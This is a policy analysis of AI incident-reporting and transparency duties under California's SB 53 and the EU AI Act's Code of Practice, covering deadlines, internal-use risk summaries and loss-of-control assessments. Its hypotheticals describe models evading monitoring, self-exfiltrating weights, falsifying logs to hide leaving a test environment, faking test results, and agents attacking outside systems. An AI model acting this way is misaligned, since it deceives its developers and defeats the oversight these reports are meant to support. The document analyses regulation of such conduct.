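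OpenAI's position on loss of control is more difficult. A model evading its developer's control is one of the three forms of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms. If it made such an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment and its results in the transparency report. If it made none, it seems to have departed from the framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the model's system card covers the subject under other headings. There, OpenAI reports that in browsing and workplace tests the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. These results are relevant, but a comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how likely a loss of control is or how bad it could be.

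No official finding on either complaint is publicly known. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter, its agents' attacks on outside computer systems. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

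### Summaries of risk from internal use

In California, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. This internal-use summary may be the only safety information that state officials routinely receive about a model that stays in-house and causes no harm, because transparency reports are due only when a model is released and most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

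Companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release, and give them broad access to code and computing systems. A model that can get around its developer's monitoring is dangerous at that stage even if no customer has used it. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they handle the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, and how they review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in-house.

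The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The act does not define "reasonable". If a company finishes an assessment on 10 January and files its summaries at the end of each quarter, Cal OES would receive the summary by 31 March, 80 days later. If the company filed every six months instead, the summary would not be due until 30 June, 171 days after the assessment, and the company might have released or replaced the model by then. A six-month schedule might be reasonable for a developer whose models change slowly, but it would be hard to justify for one that starts using a new model internally every two or three months.

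Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers can file both the summaries and incident reports. The act lists required contents for incident reports but not for the summaries, so a company could satisfy the wording with a few paragraphs. A summary must cover assessments of risk rather than list what went wrong. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer could experience many such events and still send Cal OES a short summary concluding that catastrophic risk was low.

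Tests of experimental models may also fall outside the duty. SB 53 does not define internal use, so a company could argue that it was testing a model, not using it. Models below the compute threshold are exempt. In its framework, OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, in connection with the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The framework includes no schedule for the summaries, and the act doesn't require one there, since a developer has to communicate a different schedule only to Cal OES.

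The public does not know which companies have filed summaries, how often, or what Cal OES has done with them, and has almost no way to find out. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read them. From 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents it has reviewed, but the report does not have to cover the summaries. The act also allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the Governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

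Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help an attacker or a competitor. But Cal OES could publish how many companies filed and which schedules they chose without revealing anything sensitive. The public could then at least see whether companies follow the three-month default.

The Attorney General's experience suggests that a company may share little with officials even under pressure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state's allegations concern subpoenas, not the summaries, but a subpoena is a much stronger tool than a duty to send a summary of whatever the company has assessed.

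### Yearly reviews and changes to frameworks

SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. A developer that changes nothing does not have to publish anything about the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review took place. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

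The 30-day period for publishing a changed framework starts when the company makes the change. If a company removes a safeguard requirement from its framework on 1 June and releases a model without that safeguard on 2 June, it seems to have until 1 July to publish the new framework. Its transparency report, due on 2 June, must summarise what it did to follow the framework, but readers would still be comparing the report with the old version. The act has no express rule on whether a change can take effect before publication. A rule applying a weaker framework only to models released after its publication would remove the doubt.

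A company can also put its strongest commitments in a document that the law doesn't cover. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did this shortly before SB 53 took effect by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from the Responsible Scaling Policy its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If only the compliance document is Anthropic's legal framework, changing the Responsible Scaling Policy would not start the 30-day period. Since May, OpenAI has similarly had one document for legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further.

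This is defensible because a company that risks a fine for every departure from its framework will be careful about what it includes, and a separate voluntary policy lets it set higher goals. But the SB 53 deadlines then apply to the less demanding document.

Under the Code of Practice, the provider must assess its framework every 12 months, starting from the date it places the model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. A serious incident or a near miss can be reason enough. The assessment must cover any departures from the framework since the last assessment, and the reasons for them. If the provider then updates the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. California allows 30 days for a similar document.

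### Six-monthly updates and annual audits

Under the Code, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer, on every risk the provider has identified.

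These six-monthly updates may be rare at the present pace of releases. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so its first update would be due in March 2027. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only two months before Astra, and at a similar pace Astra may no longer be among its most capable models by March. The six-monthly duty would then lapse, even if many customers were still using the model. OpenAI would still have to update the report if the case for accepting the risks weakened.

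OpenAI describes this duty more loosely than the Code does. It will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. For an update to be unnecessary under the Code, the model's tendencies and its "affordances", which include access to tools, must also have stayed the same. This difference matters for agents. If a company lets an existing model send email and run commands on a customer's servers, the model may be no more capable but can do much more damage. The Code would require an update in this case. OpenAI's short description could be read as not requiring one, though its framework elsewhere lists new integrations that materially increase risk as a possible reason to update.

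The independent audits in Illinois will take place every year from 2028. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would also have required independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition to the bill.

An audit could expose problems that the other scheduled reports rely on the company to disclose. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company carried out its annual review, or whether it made a loss-of-control assessment and left it out of the transparency report. Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the company has designed its framework to be easy to follow. That objection applies to audits that only compare a company's conduct with its own rules, but even such an audit would have been useful in the September dispute over GPT-6 Astra, where outsiders could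 not tell whether OpenAI had skipped an assessment or had simply not published it.

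## The EU's incident deadlines of two to fifteen days

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and inform national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no number of days for reporting an incident involving a general-purpose model, and the exact deadlines come from the Code of Practice.

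### From "undue delay" to a number of days

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that cannot be reversed
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
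- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must actually have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts this requirement with broader definitions that also cover events that could have caused harm but did not. Providers therefore do not have to report a near miss on its own, but when they report a serious incident, they must mention any near misses connected to it.

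Measure 9.3 of the Code sets four deadlines for the first report, depending on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

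Exfiltration covers theft by an outsider as well as self-exfiltration, in which a model gets its own weights out of secure storage. Samwald and colleagues also count unauthorised access to the weights as exfiltration, even if nobody copies them.

The two-day deadline covers only disruption that is irreversible. If an AI agent shuts down a regional power network and engineers restore it the next morning, the provider can argue that the disruption was reversible. The five-day deadline would still apply if the agent had broken into the network's computers, and the ten-day deadline would apply if someone had died. When an incident fits more than one row, the provider has to meet the shortest deadline.

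The fundamental-rights category, by contrast, has no severity requirement. Taken literally, it could cover a single case of unlawful discrimination.

The Code counts these deadlines in "days" but uses "business days" for some other documents, so weekends presumably count. A provider that discovers an infrastructure incident on a Friday evening would then have to report it by Sunday. The Code allows delays in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define the term.

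### When the days start

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which can be much later than the incident. Suppose an AI agent permanently damages a water company's pumps on 1 March, and newspapers cover the failure the next day. The provider of the underlying model reads the news, but learns that its model was involved only when the water company calls on 20 March. Its first report is due by 22 March.

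The provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even without proof. The Code counts the days from when the provider becomes "aware" of the model's involvement, and the better reading is that the days run from a reasonable suspicion. A company could argue that suspicion is not awareness, but it could then wait until the end of its investigation to report, and the words about suspicion would achieve very little. On the better reading, if the water company has good evidence on 20 March and the developer's logs confirm it on 5 April, the report is still due by 22 March.

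Model developers can easily miss incidents because customers often run the model inside their own software and see the damage first. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users and other companies report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the provider or the authorities. A provider that ignored these requirements would break a separate commitment, even if it missed no reporting deadline.

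The Code has no express rule on when the deadline starts for harm that emerges later. Suppose a provider reports a cyberattack on a hospital within five days, and learns three weeks later that a patient died because of it. The provider has known about its model's involvement in the incident from the start, so on a literal reading the ten days for reporting a death ran out before it heard of the death. It would make more sense to count the ten days from when the provider learns of the death.

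### What the first report contains

The first report must cover seven items, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. the material available on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
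7. what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do

The provider can submit two further items later. One is the root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related pattern the provider has found while monitoring its model, including data on near misses.

The chain of events is probably the hardest of the seven to reconstruct in two days. The provider can leave gaps if it records in the report that the information is missing. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

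Until an incident is resolved, the provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report, which must include the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

Suppose that a provider learns on 1 March that someone has stolen its model's weights, and that it resolves the incident on 10 June.

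| Report | Latest date |
| --- | --- |
| First report | 6 March |
| Updates | 3 April, 1 May and 29 May |
| Final report | 9 August |

The AI Office might not receive a full explanation of the theft until 9 August, 161 days after the provider discovered it. It should normally learn the cause sooner, since each update must add any further information available. The Code sets no limit on how long an incident can stay unresolved, but the provider must keep sending updates until it resolves the incident.

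If several similar incidents happen within the reporting window, the provider may cover them all in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first. The provider must also keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information the Code requires, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission wants the template to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

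In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal criticises the lack of a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This is easy to fix, but it matters in a long case such as the example above, where the provider would send the AI Office five reports on the same theft.

Neither the Code nor the Commission treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data-breach notification under the EU's data protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice. According to the Code, companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong because the evidence may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they notice an incident.

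### Why infrastructure comes before death

A provider has two days to report permanent damage to a power station and ten days to report a death. The Code does not explain why the deadline for reporting a death is longer.

The drafters most likely took three of the Code's deadlines from the Act and added the five-day deadline for cybersecurity incidents. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, already allowed two days for infrastructure incidents, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. The Code followed a year later. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

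The legislators' reasons for this order must also be inferred. A failure in one power or payment network can spread to others within hours, and an early report lets officials warn operators that use the same model. The Code lists speed, chain reactions and harm that is difficult to reverse among the features that make a systemic risk worse. It can also take longer to link a model to a death. If a person dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, someone has to read those conversations before the company can judge whether its model contributed.

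Neither explanation is fully convincing. The two-day deadline applies only when the disruption is irreversible, so the report can help protect other networks but can't save the damaged equipment. Speed can also matter after a death, since the same chatbot may be talking to other people at similar risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities among the purposes in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, but that purpose applies to all the deadlines.

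The order of the deadlines therefore doesn't reliably show how much the drafters cared about each harm. Under the Code, companies have half as long to report a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody as they have to report a death.

### Companies that have not signed the Code

Only the Code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Articles 55 and 73 have no equivalent, and Article 3(49) does not list a cybersecurity breach among the harms that make an incident serious.

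Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines.

A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", and under Article 55(2) it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Not signing may make little practical difference when a death is involved. The Commission has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply, so it would probably be sceptical of a company that took 30 days to file a report that signatories must file in ten.

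The difference could be much larger for stolen weights. If an outsider copies a model's weights but has not yet used them to harm anyone, a non-signatory could argue that no serious incident has occurred and that it has nothing to report under Article 55(1)(c). The Commission could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether copying a file counts as such harm when the owner still has the original. If the thief also took personal data, the breach would be easier to treat as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

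Even a signatory could try a version of this argument, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Its case would be weaker, however, because the Code expressly names the exfiltration of weights, and signatories have agreed to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines does not automatically break the law. If a signatory reported a breach on the seventh day instead of the fifth, the Commission would still have to decide whether the delay was "undue". Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance either.

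### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to providers of general-purpose models as such.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the deadlines | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
| Infrastructure disruption | 2 days | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
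| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Main recipient | AI Office | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |

The two-day deadline in Article 73 also covers a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

Article 73's deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident, while the Code's run from awareness of the model's involvement. These starting points may be closer than they appear, because an event is a serious incident under the Act only if an AI system led to it.

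Article 73 adds little in industries that already have their own incident rules. Under the Act, providers of AI in medical devices need to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. A&O Shearman (2025) describes the same limit for financial services and gives discriminatory loan decisions as an example of what must still be reported.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before those rules were due to apply (Cooley, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act. For many systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, but it can have little effect until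 the rules on which systems are high-risk apply. For about another year, the main incident deadlines in effect under the Act will be those for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A developer could therefore have to report one event to the AI Office under both Article 55 and Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 excludes Article 55, so it does not settle how the two duties interact.

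### Incidents with several systems or causes

The draft guidance has drawn criticism for assuming that one system causes one incident. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting with each other. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms pushed up prices without explicit agreement between sellers. It would be hard in either case to identify which system a report should cover.

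They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out. They think the draft guidance would not clearly make the attack reportable, because the harm built up over many tasks.

The Code deals with that last case better than the draft guidance does. Its list includes cyberattacks, and a model's involvement can be indirect, so the provider would have five days to report from when it reasonably suspected that the tasks belonged to one attack. The Code also recognises interaction and collusion between AI models as sources of systemic risk.

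Incidents that involve several companies remain a problem. If agents from three developers together bring down a payment network, each developer reports on its own model, and each deadline has its own starting date. One developer may know within a day that its model was involved, while another may never find out. The AI Office would have to notice that the reports describe the same event, and the Code does not require the developers to investigate it together.

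The rules can also miss small harms that add up. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises existing rules for assessing incidents one at a time. One of its examples is OpenAI's 2025 figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Each conversation might fall short of serious harm, but the total effect could be large. EU financial rules, by comparison, require firms to combine technical incidents with the same root cause.

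The paper's other example is the chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. The paper's criticism is less persuasive in this case, at least for the EU, because the fundamental-rights category has no severity threshold. A single image could be reportable if it infringed the relevant obligations, and the provider could group similar cases in one report.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to explicitly cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to give whistleblowers, researchers and the public a structured way to report incidents. They argued for these changes in the Commission's consultation, which closed in November 2025. The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly.

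## California's 15-day and 24-hour incident deadlines

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines are binding under the statute, whereas the EU's deadlines in days come from a voluntary code. But California requires reports on far fewer events than the EU Code does.

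### The four kinds of incident

The act's text in AGORA defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does property damage alone count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, on the natural reading | Yes, above $1 billion |
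| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Not needed |

Some summaries of the act do not match this text. Davis Wright Tremaine lists three kinds of incident, leaving out deception, and says the 15-day duty applies only to large developers, but the statute imposes it on every frontier developer. Property damage is also likely to confuse readers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a July 2025 draft that counted a loss of control as an incident even if it damaged only property, which the enacted version does not.

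Suppose a developer loses control of an agent, which shuts down a chain of refrigerated warehouses and ruins $400 million worth of food. If the shutdown injures nobody, the developer does not have to report it. If the agent also restarts a conveyor belt and a worker breaks a wrist, the developer must report the incident, because the act covers "bodily injury" of any severity. The act does not define bodily injury, but the term probably excludes purely psychological harm. The EU Code covers such harm if it is serious.

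The billion-dollar category covers only incidents that take one of the three forms in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack, for example, qualifies only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack falls outside the definition because the gang supervised the model. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of the bill, from September 2025.

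### Deception that harms nobody

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it has harmed nobody. An incident counts as deception only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, so misleading a customer is not enough. Openly switching off a monitor may not count either.

The act limits this category in two ways. First, it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Safety researchers often give a model a reason and an opportunity to evade monitoring, to see whether it will. If developers had to report every such result, they might run fewer of these tests. The exception depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Suppose a company is testing whether a model can find flaws in software, and the model falsifies its logs to hide that it has left the test environment. The company designed the evaluation to measure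 hacking, not deception, so the exception should not apply.

The other limit is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A coding agent that fakes a test result to finish its task has deceived its developer, but this may be little evidence of whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server and hides this from security staff is a much stronger case. The act provides no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer makes the first judgement. If it considers the risk unchanged, it will conclude that it has nothing to report, and Cal OES may never hear of the episode unless an employee or outsider reports it.

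A Cal OES deputy director told legislators in August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local.

### When the 15 days start

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but the act does not define discovery or specify how certain the developer must be. On a strict reading, the developer must know that every element of the incident is present. For a loss of control, it would have to know that it lost control of the model, that someone was injured, and that the loss of control caused the injury. On a looser reading, good evidence of all three would be enough.

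SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, started its deadline at a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. SB 53 leaves out those words, and a company could cite the omission in favour of the strict reading. However, that reading would let a slow investigation postpone the report. The legislature also declared in SB 53 that timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A court could rely on that aim to hold that a company with good evidence had discovered the incident. The looser reading fits the act's purpose better, but the wording leaves a developer room to argue for the strict one.

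### The 24-hour warning

| | 15-day report | 24-hour warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting event | Discovery of the critical safety incident | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An authority suited to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
| Required content | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Not specified |

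The developer has to choose the right authority for the warning. The police might be suitable for a threat against a building, and a public health agency for a dangerous pathogen. The developer must still report the incident to Cal OES.

The two deadlines can start on different days. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 May and sees no further danger, its report is due by 16 May. If the developer learns on 10 May that the same fault could injure more people within hours, it must also warn an authority by 11 May.

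The warning requirement has a serious gap because it applies only when the event is already a critical safety incident. Unless the case involves deception, someone must already have been injured or the damage must have passed $1 billion. Suppose a developer learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model against a hospital the next morning. If the theft has not yet injured anyone, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to tell anybody.

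In both analyses, the committee illustrates the warning with a developer that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. That discovery alone would not seem to be enough under the enacted wording, because an unused weapon has not yet caused harm. A responsible company would call the authorities anyway, and a court might read the act more broadly to cover the example.

### An example with stolen weights

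Suppose a developer discovers on 4 June that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights. The thief uses the model to attack a hospital, and the attack injures a patient. On 25 August the developer learns of the injury and its connection to the theft. Its report to Cal OES is due by 9 September, 97 days after it discovered the theft.

Under the EU Code's five-day deadline, a signatory would have to report the same theft to the AI Office by 9 June, assuming the model has systemic risk. The two due dates are 92 days apart. Ten of those days come from the difference between a 15-day and a five-day window, and the other 82 passed between the discovery of the theft and the discovery of the injury.

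California's deadline depends on what the developer learns on 25 August.

| What the developer learns on 25 August | Due in California |
| --- | --- |
| The thief has used the model, but it has caused no harm | Nothing |
| The theft has led to $300 million in damage but no injuries | Nothing |
| The theft has led to an injury, with no further danger | Report to Cal OES by 9 September |
| The theft has led to an injury, and other people are in imminent danger | Warning to a suitable authority by 26 August; report to Cal OES by 9 September |

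In each of these cases, the Code's deadline would still be 9 June.

The developer might also never connect the injury to the theft. A stolen model runs on the thief's computers, so the developer has no logs of what it does there. The hospital or the police would have to identify the model and tell the developer.

Officials could have made good use of the 82 days. Cal OES runs its reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which would be well placed to warn hospitals that an attacker had obtained a powerful model.

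### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under its text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. An incident did not need to have harmed anyone. It had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The increase in risk had to come about in one of four ways:

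- The model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request.
- Someone stole, misused or accidentally released the weights, or the weights "escaped".
- Technical or administrative controls failed critically.
- Someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

The stolen-weights example shows how much later the report became due as the law changed.

| Version | Does a theft of weights count without an injury? | Window | Recipient | Due date in the example |
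| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours from learning of the incident or reasonably believing that it occurred | Attorney General | 7 June |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes | 15 days from discovery | Attorney General | 19 June |
| SB 53, enacted in September 2025 | No | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | 9 September |

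The longer window moved the due date by only 12 days. Requiring an injury moved it by another 82.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not explain either change. In the passages of the veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, and he did not mention incident reporting. In June 2025, after the veto, a group of experts he had appointed recommended that the state combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and SB 53 adopted this combination.

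In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in New York's bill. It asked whether an effective response required faster reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to deal with an imminent threat. The committee reasoned that law enforcement could respond faster. Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour warning, and the 15-day deadline did not change. Dividing the work this way was sensible because the office that studies incidents needs reports less urgently than the agency responsible for stopping them.

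The July amendments also added a fifth kind of incident, but the final law left it out. A developer would have had to report when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. The 15 days could have started before the model was released, even if it had not harmed or deceived anyone. OpenAI would probably have had to report to the state when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capabilities in 2026.

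By September, the bill's sponsors had narrowed the definition. The theft of model weights now counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, property damage no longer counted for a loss of control, and deception had to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns" and that some incident categories now covered only incidents that "actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

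The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had complained in July that the definitions were vague and that a developer could not report on incidents in other companies' systems, which it does not control. Requiring an injury reduces the number of reports but does little to address the objection about control, because a developer is much more likely to notice a theft from its own servers than an injury that a stolen copy causes months later.

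The trade groups also wanted more time to investigate, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection is weak against the enacted version, which requires only basic facts in the report and lets the developer amend it later. The uncertainty about what counts as discovery also tends to help companies that are still investigating.

Some of the changes went against the industry. The July amendments would have let a company that unknowingly filed its first late report avoid a fine by filing within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General, as long as the delay created no material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The enacted law has no grace period, though trade groups had asked for one of at least 60 days. However, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the September version, writing that its requirements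 would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

### What happens to a report

Developers and members of the public report incidents through the same Cal OES portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. It must ask everyone who files a report why the incident qualifies, but a hospital attacked with a stolen model might not know which model the attacker used or whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

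The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Before sharing one with other officials, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The July draft's justification for this secrecy was that publishing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the act's transparency measures do not provide full public visibility.

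From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, which are meant to make up for some of this secrecy. The committee expected Cal OES to publish the summaries, but the act requires only that it send them to the legislature and the Governor. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing yet.

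The summaries may reveal little about individual incidents. If Cal OES reviews an incident in January 2027, after completing its first summary, the incident might not appear until the next one, due in January 2028. The summaries will also omit incidents reported by members of the public if Cal OES chooses not to review them. Few companies train frontier models, so even an anonymous description could identify the company involved, and Cal OES may leave out useful detail to avoid this. But a count of reports in each of the four categories would still show whether developers ever report deception.

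California has no scheduled review of its definition of a critical safety incident, although the Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Legislators can still change the incident definition themselves. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

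### Using a federal standard instead

Cal OES can adopt a regulation designating a federal incident-reporting standard that developers may follow in place of California's. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. It must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's requirements, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If the standard no longer qualifies, Cal OES must revoke the regulation that designated it.

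A developer that wants to use a designated federal standard must declare this to Cal OES. It then counts as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The state could therefore enforce otherwise voluntary federal guidance, but only against companies that have chosen to follow it.

This arrangement would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, and the committee thought it might be a step toward a national reporting system. But the federal standard need not require reports to California. If Cal OES designated a standard under which reports went only to a federal agency, the state could stop receiving them from companies that chose that option. California would then depend on the agency to share the information, and the state's yearly summary could become less complete.

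It is also unclear how close a federal deadline would have to be to California's. A 72-hour deadline for the same incidents would be stricter than 15 days. A 30-day deadline covering every theft of weights would be harder to compare, because it is longer but would often require an earlier report. In the example, the report would be due by 4 July, more than two months before California's deadline.

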